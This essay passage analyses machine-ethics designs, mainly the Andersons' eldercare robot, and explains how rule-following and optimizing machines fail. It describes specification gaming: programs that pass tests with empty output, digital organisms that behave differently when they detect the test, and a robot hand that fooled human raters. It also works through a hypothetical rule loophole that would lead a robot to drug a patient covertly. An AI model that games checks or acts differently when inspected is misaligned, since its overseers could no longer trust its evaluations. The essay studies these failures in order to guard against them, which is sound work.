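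Anderson and Anderson devised an "Ethical Turing Test" to compare the system's answers with those of ethicists. They put 28 multiple-choice questions to five ethicists, one of whom worked on the project. The questions covered medication reminding, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and no majority disagreed with it on any question.

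The project's own ethicist agreed with the system every time. Without those 28 answers, the agreement rate is 95 out of 112, or 85%, and one of the other ethicists disagreed on seven questions. About 60% of the questions repeated training cases, for which the system had to give the answer it had learned. Agreement on those shows that outside ethicists share the project's judgements. Only the remaining 11 or so questions tested whether the principles extend to new cases. These were all written descriptions, so the test didn't cover how a robot behaves with a patient present.

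### One decision, worked through

*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes simulated and real versions of a later robot that does more than hand out medicine. It has six possible actions: charge its battery, remind a patient about medicine, engage a patient who has been still for too long, warn a patient that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or look for a task.

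*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes how the robot chooses an action. The robot converts information from its sensors and the overseer into ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as "low battery" or "refused medication". A decision tree, a branching series of questions learned from an ethicist's examples, converts these perceptions into a table that rates every action on seven duties. The robot then uses its ethical principle to rank the actions and performs the highest-ranked one.

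*Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, a 2017 presentation by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, includes one such table. It fits a moment when a reminder is due, since every action except "remind" breaks a commitment.

| Duty | Remind | Charge | Notify | Warn | Engage | Seek task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honour commitments | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Stay ready | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
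| Prevent harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do good | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Avoid non-interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Respect autonomy | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prevent immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The principle compares the actions in pairs. Adding up each action's scores would not determine which one to choose, because "charge", "remind" and "seek task" all total −1.

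When the robot compares "remind" with "charge", the differential for honouring commitments is 1 − (−1) = 2. The differential for staying ready is −1 − 1 = −2, because reminding uses battery when the robot could be charging. The two actions score equally on the other five duties, so the full list of differentials, from top to bottom, is (2, −2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The list for "remind" against "notify" is (2, −1, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0). "Remind" gains 2 on autonomy here because notifying an overseer about a patient who has not yet refused anything is a serious intrusion.

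Liao and colleagues list the ten clauses of the robot's principle. The eighth has the lower bounds (1, −3, 0, −2, −4, −4, 0). An action satisfies this clause if it is better than the alternative by at least 1 on commitments, at most 3 worse on readiness, at most 2 worse on doing good, and no worse on harm or immobility. The two bounds of −4 impose no condition. Both lists of differentials meet every bound, so "remind" beats "charge" and "notify", and it beats the other three actions under the same clause.

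Two clauses can rank the same pair of actions in opposite orders, which leaves a tie. That does not happen between "remind" and any of its rivals, because each rival is worse by 2 on commitments and none of the ten clauses allows a deficit of more than 1 on that duty. Applying the clauses to all 15 pairs gives a complete ranking, from best to worst: "remind", "seek task", "charge", "engage", "warn", "notify".

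The ranking changes with the situation. In one case from Liao and colleagues, the robot has already reminded the patient, who has refused the medicine. "Warn" then ranks first and "remind" ranks last. "Warn" and "notify" prevent harm equally well, but "warn" violates autonomy by 1 and "notify" by 2, so the robot threatens to call the overseer before doing so.

### What makes this a weak agent

The robot compares six options and takes the best. On the measure of optimization described earlier, where each bit halves the number of possibilities, that is at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits of selection per choice. Taking the best of 4,096 options would be 12 bits.

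The robot chooses one action at a time. When circumstances change, it rates its possible actions again and takes the highest-rated one, without considering what that choice will allow it to do later. It could not deliberately let a patient miss a dose to gain something from the resulting emergency, because it never compares sequences of actions.

The principle stays fixed while the robot is in use. The Andersons explained in Scientific American that the learning takes place when they design the software, and that they then encode the finished principle in the robot. If the principle ranks a bad behaviour highly and the robot carries it out, the robot becomes no more likely to repeat it.

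The robot also has no separate goal that the principle obstructs. Anderson and Anderson stress that their principle selects the best action in each situation, whereas other designs use ethics only to rule actions out. They wanted ethical considerations to be able to lead a robot to help someone as well as restrain it. This design also removes the conflict in the first case that Muehlhauser and Helm considered, where a machine pursues a goal while rules forbid some ways of achieving it. If the eldercare robot deleted its principle, it would have no way to choose an action.

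This doesn't protect the robot against a badly drawn principle. The robot performs whichever action the principle ranks highest, even one that defeats the principle's purpose. Premise 3, the incentive, can therefore be true of this machine, so the protection has to come from the short list.

This list is short enough for people to check completely. Ten yes-or-no perceptions give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible situations, and six actions give 15 pairs to compare in each, so a computer has only 15,360 comparisons to make. Some combinations make no sense, such as a battery that is both low and fully charged, and Liao and colleagues propose another layer of reasoning to catch these contradictions. An ethicist who spent a minute on the winning action in each situation would finish in about 17 hours. Hardly any modern AI system allows an inspection like this. It would confirm that the robot chooses acceptably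 whenever its perceptions are accurate and its ratings are fair, but it could not show that either condition holds.

### An action that is not on the list

The principle does contain a loophole, and the robot is safe from it only because it lacks the action needed to exploit it. Suppose a designer added a seventh action, hiding the pill in the tea of the patient who has refused his medicine. This action could score +2 on preventing harm, since he would swallow the medicine, +1 on doing good, −2 on autonomy, and 0 on everything else. These ratings are invented but reasonable on the robot's scale.

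Compared with "warn", the hidden pill has the differentials (0, 0, 1, 2, 0, −1, 0). The seventh clause, with bounds (−1, −4, 1, −2, −4, −4, 0), requires an advantage of at least 1 on preventing harm and sets no condition on autonomy. The hidden pill satisfies it. It also beats the other five actions under the same clause, and no clause ranks any of them above it. Applying the principle correctly would therefore lead the robot to drug a competent adult who had said no.

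The principle includes respect for autonomy precisely to prevent acts like hiding a pill. The clause probably lacks a bound on autonomy because none of the six original actions, the worst of which is sending a message to the overseer, violates autonomy badly enough for the learner to need one. Anderson and colleagues describe the same behavior in MedEthEx, where the learner treats a region without counterexamples as acceptable until somebody supplies one. They thought this was in the spirit of going back and forth between cases and principles. It works well during design, because the designer can enter the hidden pill as a negative case and run the learner again.

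MedEthEx avoided the problem in a similar way. Its scale for autonomy leaves out −2 because forcing treatment on someone is never an option in the dilemma. In both systems, the people who drew up the options had already excluded the worst ones, which made the learned principle's task much easier.

So for this robot, the critique is right that a loophole exists (premise 1) but wrong that the machine can use it (premise 2). Premise 2 could become true even if the list stayed the same. According to Anderson and Anderson, the robot treats the winning action as a high-level goal and carries it out through smaller actions that they do not consider ethically significant in themselves. Nao reminds someone by walking up and speaking. A more capable program could do much more under the name "remind" without any change to the numbers in the table.

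### Limits and unanticipated situations

The Andersons kept each system to a limited domain. They also wrote in Scientific American that a machine should make no autonomous decision in situations where ethicists disagree about what is right. They expected agreement to be common where robots would work, because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how people should treat one another.

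Anderson and Anderson applied the limit on contested decisions to their own test results. The most contested of the four domains was reconsidering treatment, the dilemma they had built MedEthEx for. They said nobody was likely to let a machine act by itself there anyway. MedEthEx only gives advice, so a person still makes the decision.

Yet they considered it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to anticipate every decision a robot might face, and they hoped for robots that could apply principles to "new and unanticipated situations". Their example is a robot that can decide who gets the television remote and later has to decide who gets to read a new book.

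The example works because a book and a remote involve the same duties. The principle can compare options that have been rated on those duties, but it doesn't produce the ratings. In the eldercare robot, the decision tree produces them from ten perceptions, none of which would indicate a quarrel over a book.

Other situations are new because they involve a consideration that nobody has represented. In the third case of the driving example, a driver speeds to get a passenger to hospital, and the ethicist had to add duties to keep to the speed limit and to prevent imminent harm to people. The fourth case needed a wider range of numbers. GenEth can detect when two cases are represented identically but have different right answers, which means that a duty or a degree is missing, and an ethicist then supplies it. A robot on a ward at night has no ethicist to ask, and it would rate the new situation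 as though it were the old one.

MedEthEx shows how quickly a principle can become unreliable outside the cases it came from. With three duties and differentials from −4 to +4, there are 9³ = 729 possible comparisons, and the original dilemma produces only 18 of them and their 18 reversals. If two actions are alike except that one is better by 1 at preventing harm, the third of the program's four clauses selects that action, because it requires an advantage of 1 on harm. The second clause selects the other action, because it allows a disadvantage of 1. The principle therefore can't settle what looks like the easiest comparison possible. This fault never appears in the original dilemma, where differentials on harm are always even numbers.

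Anderson and Anderson called the principle's answers to untested cases "provisional", but a robot acts on those answers exactly as it acts on settled ones. They also admitted that their driving principle did not cover everything a driving system would have to do.

The rule against contested decisions is also hard to apply to unanticipated situations, because designers cannot ask ethicists whether they agree about a situation nobody has described. The robot would have to recognise that the situation was unfamiliar and then call a person. It can already call a person through "notify", one of its six actions, but it does so only when the ratings put that action first. None of its ten perceptions indicates that a situation is unfamiliar.

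## How bounded rule-following machines fail without optimizing

When the reminder robot meets an unfamiliar situation, a patient may come to harm even if the robot never looks for a loophole. In *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014), Miles Brundage argued that machine ethics may make good behaviour more likely in some situations but cannot guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world. These reasons apply to any machine, but the last two probably affect weak machines more than strong ones.

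### A side effect the robot cannot represent

Suppose a tablet is due at 10 a.m. and the reminder robot will e-mail the doctor at 2 p.m. if the patient still hasn't taken it. She refuses because yesterday's tablet made her so dizzy that she nearly fell. The robot can detect that she refused the medication, but not that she was dizzy. The doctor has entered the harm that missing the dose could do, but the software has no field for the harm that taking it could do. So the robot reminds her again at 11 a.m. and at noon. If she gives in at noon and then falls, the robot will still record a successful reminder.

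If she keeps refusing until two, the robot e-mails the doctor, who may phone to ask what is wrong, so the robot does some good by accident. If the medicine offered only a little extra comfort, the robot would e-mail nobody, and the doctor would keep prescribing a tablet that makes her dizzy.

A better ethical principle would not help her. The robot's choice depends only on what it perceives, so it does the same thing in any two situations that look the same to it. If the right actions differ, it must be wrong in at least one of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 refusals look the same to the robot, but 80 come from people who are busy and need another reminder, and 20 from people with a side effect who need a call to the doctor. Under any principle, the robot can respond correctly to at most 80 of them, however carefully the ethicists chose the training cases.

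Brundage, quoted in Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020), made a related point about systems that learn from cases. A situation may have infinitely many morally relevant features, and designers must leave most of them out to keep the system workable. A feature that made no difference among the training cases may matter in later ones.

The difficulty is related to the frame problem, which Misselhorn (2019) explains in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*. It began as a technical problem in logic-based AI. If a programmer states that a robot has moved a cup, it does not follow in classical logic that the door is still shut, so the programmer seems to need a further statement for everything the action leaves unchanged. Researchers have largely solved that version, but they have not solved the wider problem of how to sort relevant from irrelevant information when any new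 fact might matter. What a patient drank at breakfast usually does not affect whether she should take a tablet, but grapefruit juice interferes with some medicines.

The reminder robot does not face this problem while working, because its designers decided in advance which ten facts were relevant, though they could still decide wrongly. Misselhorn objects that the Andersons' early system, with its three duties, left out dignity, bodily integrity and privacy, and did not separate physical health from mental well-being. The later robot has seven duties, but none of them is about dignity or privacy. Misselhorn does not conclude that principles are useless, since they can still cover part of morality.

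### Wrong readings

An obvious repair is to add an eleventh perception, "reports a side effect", but this fails if the robot mishears the patient. Suppose the robot asks whether anything is wrong, she answers that she is dizzy, and the speech recogniser transcribes "dizzy" as "busy". The new perception then has the wrong value, and the robot keeps reminding her.

Even if each of the original ten perceptions were right 99% of the time, with independent errors, all ten would be right in only about 90% of decisions (0.99¹⁰). Many of the errors would not change the robot's choice. But an ethicist who checked all 1,024 combinations of perceptions would not find the errors that did, because that check covers what the robot does with its perceptions, not whether they are correct.

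People can also enter wrong information, and in MedEthEx much may depend on a single entry. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes its advice about a patient who refuses an antibiotic that could save his life. MedEthEx advises the health worker to try again to change his mind, because he may not foresee the consequences, and so his refusal may be less than fully autonomous. In the training case, the patient refused for long-standing religious reasons, and the right answer was to accept his refusal. The danger to the patient is much the same in both cases. A person has to judge whether the refusal is fully autonomous, and a mistake reverses the advice.

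Most published systems have had little exposure to bad sensor data. Only 27% of those that Tolmeijer and colleagues reviewed process their input automatically, and the rest need a person to prepare it. Tests on carefully prepared cases can show whether a principle gives the right answers, but they show little about how often a robot on a ward would start from the wrong facts.

### When every option is bad

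The reminder robot always has a highest-ranked action, but the ranking compares the options only with one another. Duty differentials are differences between the actions' scores, so if every action becomes 2 points worse at preventing harm, the differentials and the ranking stay the same.

Suppose a patient has a severe reaction at night while the robot's network connection is down. None of the six actions can help her, so each should score −2 for preventing harm. The robot then makes the same choice as it would if they all scored 0, and it may roll away to charge its battery. A designer could add a minimum standard, so that the robot sounds a loud alarm whenever even its best action scores −2 on harm. Someone would have to think of the alarm beforehand and add it as a seventh action.

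Designs with hard rules have the opposite problem. Nallur describes "governors", modules that check a machine's plans and block any that break a rule. If every plan breaks one, the governor blocks them all and the machine does nothing. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that a decision not to act also has a moral dimension. Nallur also reports work on autonomous aircraft in which researchers proved mathematically that the planner would choose a plan with the fewest ethical violations if every plan had some. The proof covers only contexts the designers foresaw.

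Many conflicts in care have an acceptable answer, but it varies from patient to patient. Misselhorn asks how often, and how obtrusively, a robot should intervene when somebody hasn't moved for a while. Someone afraid of falling may welcome the interruption, while someone who values independence may find it infuriating, so a fixed principle will be wrong for one of them. She proposes a system that starts from a framework of values drawn from interviews with the people concerned, learns how its user ranks those values, and keeps adjusting. This would help when those values conflict, but it would not add any that the interviews had missed.

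### One robot and two people to rescue

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, tested a simple rescue rule on small wheeled robots. Robot A had to cross an arena with a virtual hole in it. A second robot, H, stood in for a human who could not see the hole and was heading straight for it. H would turn aside to avoid a collision if A came close enough, so A could save H by getting in its way.

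Robot A relied on a "consequence engine", a simulation of itself, H and the arena. Every half second, the engine tested about 30 possible moves, simulating ten seconds of each, which it could do because it ran about 600 times faster than real time. Winfield and colleagues illustrate the rule with just four moves, rating the danger of each from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

| Move | Danger to the robot | Danger to the human |
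|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the move that is least dangerous for the human. Here that is "ahead right", a slow collision that keeps her out of the hole. The word "equally" causes the same problem as differentials. If "ahead right" were impossible, the human would face a danger of 10 whatever the robot did, so the first condition would hold and the robot would choose a move that is safe for itself, just as if she were safe.

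With one human to rescue, robot A succeeded in every run. The team then added a third robot, H2, to act as a second human at the same distance from the hole, and ran the experiment 33 times. Winfield (2014) reports in a blog post, also titled *Towards an Ethical Robot*, that A rescued one of the two in 16 runs, both in three, and neither in 14, for a total of 22 out of 66 "humans".

In the 14 complete failures, A clearly had time to save one robot. In the videos, A started towards one, detected the danger to the other and changed course, until it was too late to reach either. Winfield called this dithering. The successes depended largely on small differences in starting positions and timing, which made the engine detect one danger before the other.

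A rule telling A to pick one robot at random and finish that rescue first would probably have prevented most of these failures. If there was always time to save one, the rule should have saved at least 33 of the 66. One reader commented under the post that robots in Isaac Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn* choose at random when two harms are exactly equal. Winfield's team had left out any rule for the dilemma, partly because they thought ethicists should decide it and partly to see what the robot would do in a balanced case.

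The experiment also gave robot A better information than a care robot would be likely to have. An external camera system tracked every robot's position, and the programmers supplied the hole's location. The world model was fixed in advance, so A could not have responded if someone had moved the hole. Winfield told the magazine Elektor that the method works provided the robot can sense the world well enough and represent it accurately in its internal model.

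### Deciding in time

Robot A calculated quickly enough but lost time by changing its choice. Brundage was concerned that working out the consequences could itself take too long. He relied on Reynolds (2005), who had estimated in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations* how much computation different ethical theories require. Brundage concluded that the computation grows exponentially with the number of people affected, the number of available actions and how far ahead the machine looks. Reynolds put deontology, which judges actions by duties, in the same complexity class as consequentialism, which judges them by results.

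The work can grow quickly with the number of steps. Suppose the reminder robot considered six actions of its own and six responses from the patient at each step. That makes 36 combinations per step and about 60 million over five steps, which a computer checking a million a second would finish in about a minute. Ten steps would take the same computer more than a century.

Real programs use shortcuts, so this shows only what an exhaustive search would require. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) calls Brundage's treatment informal and Reynolds's analysis embryonic, and aims to classify ethical problems more rigorously by the time and memory needed to solve them.

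### What a narrow domain removes

In their survey, Tolmeijer and colleagues reply briefly to Brundage that a machine built for one domain, with no attempt at general intelligence, avoids some of the limits he describes, including the lack of knowledge and computing power. This reply applies to the reminder robot but not to most of the published designs, because most of the systems they reviewed had no particular domain.

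The reply is right about computing power. The robot's principle requires only 15 comparisons per decision, which any computer can make in an instant. But the robot is fast because it looks only one action ahead and considers only ten facts. The designers reduced the computation by leaving things out, and anything they left out could be the missing feature in some future case.

The reply is only partly right about knowledge. A narrow job reduces what the designers must know about the job, such as doses and intervals, but not what can happen to the patient. She may fall, lose her husband or react badly to a tablet, and any of these can change what the robot ought to do. A care robot built on a language model might recognise a complaint that nobody had listed, though nobody could then check all of its choices in advance.

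Some of the difficulty that comes from ethics itself also remains in a narrow domain. Misselhorn's patients disagree about the value of privacy and independence even though they all need the same kind of care. Graff (2024) suggests in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* that artificial moral agents may be feasible in restricted areas of public morality where moral sensitivity plays a smaller role. Home care does not look like one of those areas, because a good carer notices, for example, when a patient who says she is fine is holding on to the furniture.

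Brundage also claimed that machine ethics would not ensure good social outcomes even if engineers solved it technically. The reply doesn't dispute this, and Tolmeijer and colleagues identify other problems, including the loss of meaningful human control over decisions such as which targets a weapon attacks. Their survey provides little evidence that narrow systems work well in practice, because more than half of the authors they reviewed offered no evaluation or only an informal one.

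They also discuss decision support, in which the machine advises and a person decides. This might help the dizzy patient more than narrowing the domain any further. A nurse who saw that the patient had refused her tablet would probably ask why.

### One changed line

Rules can also fail because somebody alters them, by accident or on purpose. Nallur describes an experiment by Vanderelst and Winfield, who gave a humanoid robot a version of Asimov's three laws. The robot predicted the results of its planned actions, and its program penalised harm to people most heavily, then disobedience, then damage to the robot. Nallur warns that a small change in the code, even a typing error, could reverse these priorities.

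In 2018, Vanderelst and Winfield deliberately demonstrated the danger by making small changes to a robot that had protected a person's interests. The same machinery then led it to compete with her or work against her.

The rule about the hole shows why so little has to change. It selects the move with the least danger to the human, which is "ahead right", with a danger of 4. If somebody replaces "least" with "most", the robot chooses among the three moves rated 10, none of which saves her. A robot has to predict what will harm a person to protect her, and the same prediction can be used against her. The altered robot does exactly what its new rule was written to make it do, so it has not found a loophole.

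### Frequency, size and repair

How often a machine fails in these ways depends on its surroundings and its equipment. If one patient in twenty reacts badly to a medicine, the reminder robot will be unable to represent the problem for about one patient in twenty, and this rate will not change as the robot is used. Unlike a machine that learns from its score, which can steer towards a loophole, the robot does not steer towards these cases. Missing features and bad readings are therefore likely to be much more common than loopholes in a weak machine with fixed rules. They are also the same in every robot of the same model.

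Restricting a machine to a few mild actions limits the harm it can do through a loophole, but not the harm it can cause by failing to act. A patient could die of a reaction that the reminder robot fails to report.

Repairs to failures that involve no optimizing tend to last longer than repairs to loopholes. When Liu and colleagues patched their rules, the models they were training found ways round the patches. Winfield's robot, by contrast, would not look for a way round a tie-breaking rule. Yampolskiy, who believes that people cannot fully control advanced AI, accepts that engineers can in theory counteract every bad decision of a narrow system, because it has a finite number of choices.

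That argument covers the system's choices, but noticing that something is wrong is harder, because the same perceptions can arise from countless situations. The log of the dizzy patient's morning shows a refusal, two reminders and a dose taken at noon, so somebody has to talk to her to find the fault.

Each added yes-or-no perception also doubles the number of combinations that a complete check must cover. An ethicist who spent a minute on each combination could review ten perceptions in 17 hours but would need 34 hours for eleven. Twenty perceptions have 1,048,576 combinations, which would take almost nine years of full-time work to review.

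## How comparing more options exposes gaps in a rule

Unlike the robot that kept reminding a dizzy patient about her tablet, some machines search through possible actions. Such a machine can also fail by coming across an action that satisfies its rule but defeats the rule's purpose. The more options it compares, the more likely this becomes, even if the machine doesn't understand the rule.

### The effect of numbers alone

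If each of *n* independent options has a chance *p* of being a loophole that scores well, the chance that they include at least one such loophole is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Options compared | If 1 option in 1,000 is a loophole | If 1 in 10,000 is |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

The right-hand column shows the effect of better drafting. A designer who closes nine out of ten loopholes greatly reduces the risk, but the risk returns to its original level if the machine compares ten times as many options.

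The model gives only the chance that a loophole is among the options, and the machine will choose the loophole only if it scores higher than everything else. The model also treats options as independent, although most searches produce many near-copies. If 1,000 options are really 50 groups of 20, and each group is either all loopholes or has none, the chance of a loophole drops from 63% to about 5%. Finally, the model treats options as random draws, but the reminder robot's six actions came from designers who had already left out the worst ones. For a list like that, *p* may be far below one in a thousand.

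Repetition can raise the risk again. A machine that compares six new options at every decision will have considered 1,200 after 200 decisions, with about a 70% chance that at least one was a loophole. The reminder robot has the same six actions every day, so its total doesn't grow this way.

### Why the best-scoring option is often at the limit

A program that compares many options also tends to choose one at the limit of what a rule allows. Suppose a program sets the length of home-care visits and scores higher for every minute it saves, but a rule requires each visit to last at least 15 minutes. The best-scoring visit lasts exactly 15 minutes, although whoever wrote the rule probably expected most patients to get more.

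LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, connect examples like this to a standard result in mathematics. If the score and the constraints are all linear, and the score can't grow without limit, some corner of the permitted region is among the best solutions. The result doesn't hold for every problem. If the score measured patients' health, and patients did best after 30-minute visits, the program would choose 30 minutes and the rule wouldn't affect its choice.

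A rule is holding an optimizer at the limit it sets if the optimizer would score higher without the rule. LaCroix and Bengio apply this test to companies and laws, and they take corporate lobbying against regulation as strong evidence that companies would often score higher without the laws. The home-care program would certainly score higher without its rule, because it could then cut visits to ten minutes.

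A machine that compares more options tends to get closer to the limit. If the program draws visit lengths at random between 15 and 45 minutes and keeps the shortest, the shortest of six will average about 19 minutes, and the shortest of 1,000 will average about 15 minutes and two seconds.

Choosing the limit leaves no margin for a mistake in the rule, even when it isn't a loophole. Suppose patients actually need 18 minutes. Under the same faulty rule, the program that compares six lengths will still choose an adequate visit 53% of the time, while the program that compares 1,000 will almost never do so.

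LaCroix and Bengio conclude that explicit rules are a poor way to specify moral behaviour. As a machine's possible actions vary in more ways, the number of rules needed to approximate a principle such as "do no harm" may grow exponentially. They prefer implicit specifications, which people or learning systems can apply without spelling them out, and cite how much machine translation improved after Google switched to deep learning.

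That improvement is good evidence that a learned system can represent judgements too complicated to write down, but weaker evidence that those judgements will hold up when something else optimizes against them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts from AI researchers, and in one of them human judgement itself did not hold up. People watched videos of a simulated robot hand and judged whether it was grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers had to add visual cues that made depth easier to see.

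### When unethical options look more profitable

A machine chooses a loophole only if the loophole scores best. Beale, Battey and colleagues (2020), in *An unethical optimization principle*, worked out when that is likely. They consider an AI that searches for the business strategy with the highest apparent return. They count a strategy as unethical if customers, regulators or others might penalise the company if they learned about it. They cite a 2018 British newspaper report that several car insurers quoted appreciably higher premiums to a "Mohammed Smith" than to a "John Smith" with otherwise identical details.

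Suppose an ethical strategy and an unethical one would earn the same after fines and boycotts. The AI's estimate leaves out these penalties, so the unethical strategy looks better by the amount of the penalties. Penalties also vary in size, so the apparent returns of unethical strategies usually vary more than those of ethical ones, which puts more unethical strategies at the very top.

Beale and colleagues write *η* for the proportion of available strategies that are unethical and *p*ᵤ for the probability that the AI picks one of them. Their unethical odds ratio, Υ (capital upsilon), is

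Υ = [*p*ᵤ / (1 − *p*ᵤ)] ÷ [*η* / (1 − *η*)].

If Υ is 1, the AI is no more likely to pick an unethical strategy than somebody choosing at random. If Υ is 10 and 5% of the strategies are unethical, the AI picks an unethical one about 35% of the time. If 1% are unethical, it does so about 9% of the time.

According to the principle, an AI that maximises return is disproportionately likely to choose an unethical strategy unless its objective sufficiently accounts for that risk. An example with invented figures shows this likelihood rising with the number of options. Suppose one strategy in ten is unethical, returns follow a bell curve, and unethical strategies look better on average by half a standard deviation. A random choice is unethical 10% of the time. The best-looking of ten strategies is unethical about 20% of the time, the best of 1,000 about 34%, and the best of 10,000 about 42%.

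This probability approaches 1 as the number of strategies grows if returns follow a bell curve and the unethical strategies have either higher average returns or more variable ones. If returns are exponential, the unethical strategies' returns must be more variable. If returns are fat-tailed, meaning that extreme values are fairly common among ethical and unethical strategies alike, Υ levels off at (1 + *γ*)^*ν*, where *γ* is the extra spread among unethical strategies and *ν* is larger for thinner tails. For *ν* = 7, an extra spread of 5% gives an Υ of about 1.4, and 50% gives about 17. If 5% of strategies are unethical, the AI would pick one about 7% of the time in the first case and 47% in the second.

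A wide search is dangerous only if unethical strategies tend to have higher or more variable returns than ethical ones. Otherwise, Υ stays at 1 however many strategies the AI compares. Beale and colleagues call their model deliberately oversimplified, and its main results assume that returns are independent, though similar strategies usually earn similar amounts. Their definition of "unethical" also leaves out any harm that nobody is likely to punish.

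They suggest that regulators inspect the highest-scoring strategies first, since unethical ones collect near the top of the ranking. If 30 of the top 100 are unethical and Υ is 10, their formula implies that about 4% of all the strategies are unethical. Before releasing a machine, a designer of ethical rules could similarly have a program search widely for actions that the rules rate highly, then inspect those at the top of the list. The machine itself would not need to do the search.

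### Taking a good option instead of the best one

Another way to limit the danger is to stop the machine from always choosing the highest-scoring action. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person would take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*.

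Taylor proved that the expected cost of this choice is at most 1/*q* times the expected cost of drawing from the base distribution. The quantilizer never gives an action more than 1/*q* times its original probability, so each action's contribution to the expected cost can grow by at most that factor. This holds even if nobody knows which actions are costly.

Suppose a human carer would do something disastrous once in 10,000 decisions. A quantilizer that imitated the carer and chose from the top 10% would do it at most once in 1,000 decisions, and one that chose from the top 1% at most once in 100. A maximizer with the same options would do it every time if the disastrous action had the highest score.

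Taking the best of *n* random draws gives a similar guarantee, because an action must be drawn to be chosen, and *n* draws make it at most *n* times as likely to appear as a single draw. If a machine asked for six suggestions from a system imitating a good carer and took the highest-scoring one, its expected harm would be at most six times the carer's.

The guarantee depends on the base distribution. If the carer often does harm, a quantilizer may do it up to 1/*q* times as often. Taylor also showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they make many decisions in a row. If some harm occurs only when two particular choices coincide, a machine that picks from the top 10% each time could make that combination 100 times as likely, because each choice can become ten times as likely. Quantilizers also have a problem where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

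The eldercare robot always takes the highest-ranked action, so it is safe only if every action on its list is tolerable. A quantilizer can be safe even with a few terrible actions available, provided they are rare enough in the base distribution.

### Loopholes found without intelligence

Evolutionary algorithms search widely without any intelligence. They make many versions of a program or design, change them at random, score them, and copy the ones that score best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects 32 first-hand accounts of such algorithms surprising the researchers who ran them.

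Several accounts involve GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolving changes until the software passes a set of tests. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers correctly, using tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's repair made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order. In another project, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used no processor time.

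Charles Ofria's experiment was closer to a rule enforced by inspection. He was evolving digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy faster. After every mutation, his system tested the mutant separately and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed constant at first and then began to rise. The organisms had evolved to stop copying whenever they received the test's inputs, which were always the same.

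Householders who blocked their windows until the tax assessor had gone used a similar trick, but unlike the organisms, they knew they were being assessed. Ofria changed the test so that its inputs matched the normal environment. Organisms then evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped them up, so some passed the test by luck. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

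A physical machine can even find options its designers did not have in mind. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment, published by Bird and Layzell in 2002, in which an evolutionary algorithm designed real electronic circuits. The circuits were supposed to produce a steady signal at 25,000 cycles a second, but the experimenters deliberately withheld capacitors, which normally control the timing. One circuit got a nearly perfect score without oscillating stably. It acted as a radio receiver, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplifying signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The scoring system sampled the output for only two thousandths of a second, and the signal the circuit picked up was steady enough for that long.

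These collections can't show how often such things happen, because both teams looked for surprising accounts, and Lehman and colleagues selected theirs from 90 submissions. But one clear case is enough to refute the claim that constraints fail only under strong optimization, if "strong" means intelligent. Lehman and colleagues point out that evolution has no foresight, and a program that returns an empty list has almost no intelligence.

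The claim is more plausible if "strong" means that the process compares many options. Lehman and colleagues mention an experiment by Adrian Thompson in which an algorithm evolved a circuit over 5,000 generations. If each generation had 50 circuits, a modest figure invented for illustration, there would be 250,000 candidates, compared with six for the reminder robot.

### Searching in training and searching in use

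Machine ethicists therefore have a good reply to these examples. The systems found their loopholes through long searches with thousands of attempts, and the reminder robot, which has six actions and a fixed principle, does not search this way.

The reply doesn't cover every machine that looks as simple as the robot, because the search may have finished before anyone switched the machine on. Dharna and colleagues also describe how Ha and Schmidhuber trained a tiny controller to play the video game Doom inside a neural network's imitation of the game. The controller learned to move in ways that kept the monsters from shooting fireballs, and its movements could put out a fireball that had begun to form. This worked only because of flaws in the imitation, so the same moves would fail in the real game.

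Once training ends, a controller like that is a weak agent in most respects. It may no longer learn, it has only a few moves available, and it has no information about people, but it keeps any loophole that training found. The buyer of a care robot would therefore need to know how its makers produced the program, as well as how many actions the robot can take. If they wrote the program by hand or learned it from a few cases, it is unlikely to contain a loophole that a search selected for its high score, but it may contain several if they let a network try millions of actions against a score.

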